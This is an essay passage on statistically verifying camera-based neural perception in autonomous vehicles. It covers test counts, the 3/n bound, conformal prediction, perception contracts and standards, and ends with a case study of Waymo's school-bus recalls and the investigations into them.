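Suppose the searcher has already found failures in many similar networks, the generator covers the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and the team has spent a large budget on searching the final network. Finding nothing would then be real evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the network has a serious failure mode, and d the probability that the search would find such a mode if it existed. After an empty search, the probability that the mode exists is

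π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

If π is 50% and d is 90%, this comes to 9%. If d is only 10%, it comes to 47%, so the team has learned almost nothing from the search.

The argument therefore depends on d, which the team can try to measure by planting failures. It could train 20 networks, leaving one condition, such as rain or a runway crossing, out of each network's training pictures, and count how often the searcher finds the gap. If the searcher finds 18 of the 20 gaps, d is roughly 90% for gaps of that kind. Real failures may be harder to find than planted ones, though, and those that survive several rounds of retraining probably are.

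Even a good estimate of d gives only the probability that a serious failure mode exists, not how often the vehicle will encounter it.

### The road, the rate and the harm

Generators leave things out. If a generator can reproduce a share g of real driving conditions, the failure rate on the road is

g · p_in + (1 − g) · p_out,

where p_in and p_out are the failure rates on conditions inside and outside its range. Suppose the generator covers 99% of driving, the network never fails there, and it fails 10% of the time on everything else. It then fails once in every 1,000 real inputs, and no amount of further searching with that generator will reveal this. The network may also treat a real picture differently from a generated picture of the same scene, because of dirt on the lens, for example.

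Search effort also doesn't give the probability of failure on the road, even when the search is random and covers the right conditions. Suppose the only remaining failures involve a bus at one bend in low sun, and these images make up one ten-millionth of the input space. Uniform sampling would need ten million tests on average to find one, but a robotaxi that works near that bend might meet the bus there every sunny morning.

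Finally, the search counts every failure equally, regardless of how much harm it could cause. Suppose a network fails on 100 of every 100,000 pictures, and only one of those failures could cause a crash. If retraining removes 95 of the harmless failures, the next failure takes 20 times as long to find, but the vehicle is as dangerous as before.

The team can still include the search in a safety case as a record of the hazards they found and repaired, but they have to estimate the failure rate with a different kind of test.

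### Thirty thousand tests

Suppose a team draws n inputs independently from the operating distribution, runs the final network on them and sees no failures. Setting the probability of such a clean run, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. To claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁴, the team therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

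The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a good network was before the run.

A failure during the test makes the claim more expensive but does not rule it out:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to claim 10⁻⁴ |
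|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The team has to choose n in advance. If it keeps adding tests until the bound looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

To have a good chance of passing, the network must also have a true failure rate well below the claimed one. A network with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would pass all 30,000 tests only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 28 times lower than the rate the team wants to demonstrate. The retraining loop is useful here because it can produce a network good enough to pass, but it can't replace the test.

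A large set of images may contain few independent samples. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes, but they may all show the same road in the same kind of weather. Separate encounters, such as approaches to different junctions on different days, are a better unit to count.

Tests from a directed search can't count towards the 30,000 unless the team reweights them, because the search doesn't sample from the operating distribution. Reweighting, which Uesato and colleagues did for the humanoid, requires knowing how likely each test would be on a real road.

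The car detector's random search comes closer. At 0.31 seconds per test, it can test about 580,000 pictures in 50 hours. If the last search had found no failures among that many, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 190,000. That would have been a strong result for the generator's pictures, but it would not have bounded the failure rate on a real road.

### What survives retraining

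The bound applies only to the network that the team tested. Strictly, retraining resets the test count to zero, as Koopman, Kane and Black argue for test miles, but the team can sometimes reuse some of the earlier testing work.

Test results for the old network don't apply to the retrained one, but the team may be able to reuse the test pictures. If it has 30,000 labelled road pictures that it has never used for training, searching for counterexamples or model selection, it can run the new network on them in minutes. The pictures stop being a valid test once the team uses the results to choose networks or training data. Tests of a whole vehicle can't reuse recorded pictures either, because a different steering command would have led to different pictures.

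Another option is to compare the two networks. The new one can fail only where the old one failed or where they disagree, so

p_new ≤ p_old + P(the networks disagree).

Counting disagreements takes much less work than testing because it needs no labels. Suppose the old network's failure rate has an upper bound of 10⁻⁴, and the two networks give the same answer on 300,000 fresh, unlabelled pictures. The disagreement rate is then below 10⁻⁵, so the new network's failure rate is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Each of the first two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the combined bound holds with 90%.

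Retraining will change some answers, since that is its purpose. People can label only the inputs on which the old and new networks disagree, and count the regressions. If the output is a number, such as a position, the team also has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

The weakest argument for partial credit is that the same process produced both networks, so the new one is probably about as good. A team could express this by counting each old test as a fraction of a new one. At a fraction of 0.2, 30,000 old tests would count as 6,000 new ones, leaving 24,000 to run. But choosing 0.2 over 0.02 seems hard to defend, particularly when the team chose the new training data to change the network's behaviour.

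### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, 10⁻⁴ is far from good enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, where a typical target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take about 340 years.

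Multiplying the failure rates of two separately developed systems is a valid shortcut only if their failures are independent. If each fails once in 100,000 uses, both would then fail together once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli argued that independence is itself an assumption, and that testing it to the required precision is just as infeasible. The same problem arises with a camera and a second sensor.

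Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose someone starts with no information about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The probability of operating without failure for another t₀ hours is only 50%. A year without failure therefore supports even odds of a second such year, and gives very little evidence about the next thousand years.

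Road vehicles have less extreme targets, but demonstrating them by driving still takes many miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the US drivers' rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Later work tries to reduce the burden by using evidence from before the test. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start with a probability that the software has no faults, perhaps based on engineers' proofs that parts of it are correct. They make the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining probability. The table applies this reasoning to a system that has just completed n uses without failing.

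| Belief before testing | Chance of another n uses without failure | Chance of another 10n |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 9% |
| 50% chance that it never fails | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% chance that it never fails | at least 97% | at least 93% |

The improvement is large, but most of it comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs good evidence. It is hard to justify for perception. A short program may well have no faults, but few engineers would give a network that reads camera images a serious chance of never failing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapt the method to autonomous vehicles by starting from the belief that the failure rate already meets some very low target. A capable search that found nothing could help support such a belief, and that is probably its most useful role in a numerical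 argument. The team would still have to explain how it derived the probability from the search result.

### Proving things about a vehicle with a camera

Nobody can write down what a car looks like, but engineers can often work out how wrong the perception may be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. A *perception contract* states this limit. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, e the environment, h(x, e) the perception output, and R a set of safe states within which the right control actions can keep the vehicle. As Miao and colleagues define it, the contract assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs, under two conditions:

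- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment considered, the actual output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to a next state that is also in R.

Suppose a car stays in its lane as long as its estimated position is never off by more than 30 centimetres. M(x) is then the range of positions within 30 centimetres to either side of the true position. Proving correctness requires a model of the car and its controller but not of the images. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping, a drone landing and formation flight.

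Conformance is the difficult condition, because it concerns the network. Miao and colleagues explain that researchers check it empirically, by comparing recorded inputs and outputs. With the proof, testing therefore has to establish how often the estimate is more than 30 centimetres out, instead of how often the car leaves its lane, and the 3/n rule applies to both. This is still progress, because engineers can measure the error with precise satellite positioning, without defining a lane. Imperfect conformance may also explain why the correction that Miao and colleagues built from a learned contract failed in 12 of their 45 unsafe scenarios.

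*Conformal prediction* takes the limit from data. Record N errors on representative inputs, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The next error will be no larger than this limit with probability at least 1 − α, provided it comes from the same source as the others, so that every ordering of the N + 1 errors is equally likely. With 999 errors and α at 5%, the limit is the 950th smallest error. For an α of 10⁻⁴, the team needs at least 9,999 errors. That is fewer than 30,000 because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of errors the team might have recorded, not with 95% confidence for the set it has.

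Errors in successive pictures from one drive are related, so the unit has to be a whole drive. The simplest approach sets a separate limit for each moment and divides α among them. With 100 moments and an α of 5%, each moment gets 0.05%, and the limits become very wide. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that perception errors often depend on the vehicle's state, since a camera picture may blur at high speed, for example. It divides the possible states into regions, calculates a limit for each region, and uses the limits to compute every state the vehicle could reach.

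Their method assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are known, that the controller is fixed, and that the recorded drives are independent samples from the conditions of use. They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than those computed with limits that depended only on time. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that a vehicle avoids a wall, but they do not improve its driving.

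A guarantee of this kind can fail when the vehicle moves to a new city or the weather changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how far it still applies, in three steps:

1. They record drives in the original environment and build a simplified model of the system. The model gives a range for each probability, such as how often the perception places the car too far left.
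2. A model checker calculates the worst case over all these ranges. The result is an upper limit β on the probability of violating the safety requirement.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the system there still falls within the ranges.

The resulting claim is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. As an example of the third step, suppose one range runs from 5% to 9% and all rates were equally plausible beforehand. If the error occurs in 70 of 1,000 new samples, the true rate is in the range with a probability of about 98%. If it occurs in 120, the probability is well under 1%, and the old safety result no longer provides much evidence about the new environment.

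Peper and colleagues tested this check on a synthetic route-following task and on Mountain Car with a camera. It reliably distinguished systems in the original conditions from systems in changed ones. In principle, a team could run the same check after retraining, with the new network in place of the new environment, and would then have a principled basis for claiming partial credit. Peper and colleagues did not test this use, and even retraining that greatly improved the perception could push it outside the old ranges.

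All of these guarantees rest on samples. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids sampling by modelling how the image forms. It splits a scene into objects and describes how each one shifts or rotates in the image when the state changes. From this it calculates bounds on every pixel, then on the controller's action and the next state. Unlike proofs about tiny pixel changes, this method can cover an object that moves across the image.

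The proof holds if the real picture is made up of those objects moving in those ways. This is true of the three simple simulations Estornell and colleagues used, including a pole balancing on a cart, and they report tight bounds on the reachable states there. A street currently has far too many objects, shadows and reflections for anyone to describe this way. Retraining is less of a problem for this method than for the others, because the description of the scene stays the same and the team only has to rerun the proof.

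### What standards require

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a detector that misses a car. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. A counterexample search turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and retraining may then make them harmless. But neither step measures how many unknown ones are left, so the search alone can't show that their risk is acceptable.

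ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including its training data, the argument for its safety and monitoring after release. In a retraining loop, the growing set of counterexamples therefore needs the same care as the original data.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a failure rate or a number of test miles. Developers must update the safety case as the product changes and monitor indicators that could show that one of its claims is false. For instance, if the case claims that a vehicle always stops for school buses, each violation counts against that claim.

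The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers who follow it define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them and evaluate the model on separate test data. A network retrained after approval would presumably need new evidence on each point.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

An investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how a software change can invalidate earlier evidence. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened it in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a school bus that had stopped for children. NHTSA noted that Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and judged from this mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

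Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December because cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The system sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved it to let the bus through.

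According to Waymo, this was a regression. The feature for getting out of the way already existed, but the behaviour first appeared with the August release. The 100 million miles up to July were driven on earlier software, so they could not have revealed it. Waymo also attributes the fault to prediction and decision-making, not to a failure to see the bus, and describes the remedy only as a software update, without mentioning retraining.

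Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed the update between 5 and 17 November after what it calls successful validation. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. But the fault may not explain every violation. Before the recall, Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 incidents. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations "since May 2025". If the first was in May, it came before the release that Waymo blames.

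At least four of the Austin violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The Austin district had counted 24 violations in total by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, examined one of them and gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.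 Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

This sequence differs from the one in the recall. The question suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were active, so perception may have played a part. A person's wrong answer also played a part, and a test of the perception network alone would have missed the person's error. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected to take 12 to 14 months.

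Waymo collected more data with Austin ISD, recording "various light patterns and conditions", according to a company statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The aim was apparently to help the cars recognise school buses, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). This resembles the data-collection step of a retraining loop, but neither account establishes that Waymo retrained a network on the recordings.

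The Texas Tribune also quotes Pickford, a school police official, as saying that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a ticket goes to one driver and the fleet has thousands of cars. But those cars share software, so a fault can recur in any of them until the company fixes it.

Waymo told CBS News that it handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week and is safer around school buses than human drivers. It also said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Human drivers pass far more buses, so comparing 24 violations with 10,000 shows little without the number of encounters for each group.

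In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under review came after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out what caused them. We can't tell from a count of violations whether the update failed or fixed the fault it targeted and left others in place.

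On 20 November, less than two weeks into the inquiry, Waymo announced two further recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand.

Waymo replied to the school-bus inquiry that it had received no citations since March 2026. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped school buses a week over about 21 school weeks, it had 42,000 encounters, and the 3/n rule gives a rough upper bound of one violation in 14,000. The 2,000 is a guess based on "thousands", and the calculation assumes every violation led to a citation. In Austin, cameras on the buses record violations, but a district without them could miss many. The bound also holds only if the software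 has not changed since March.
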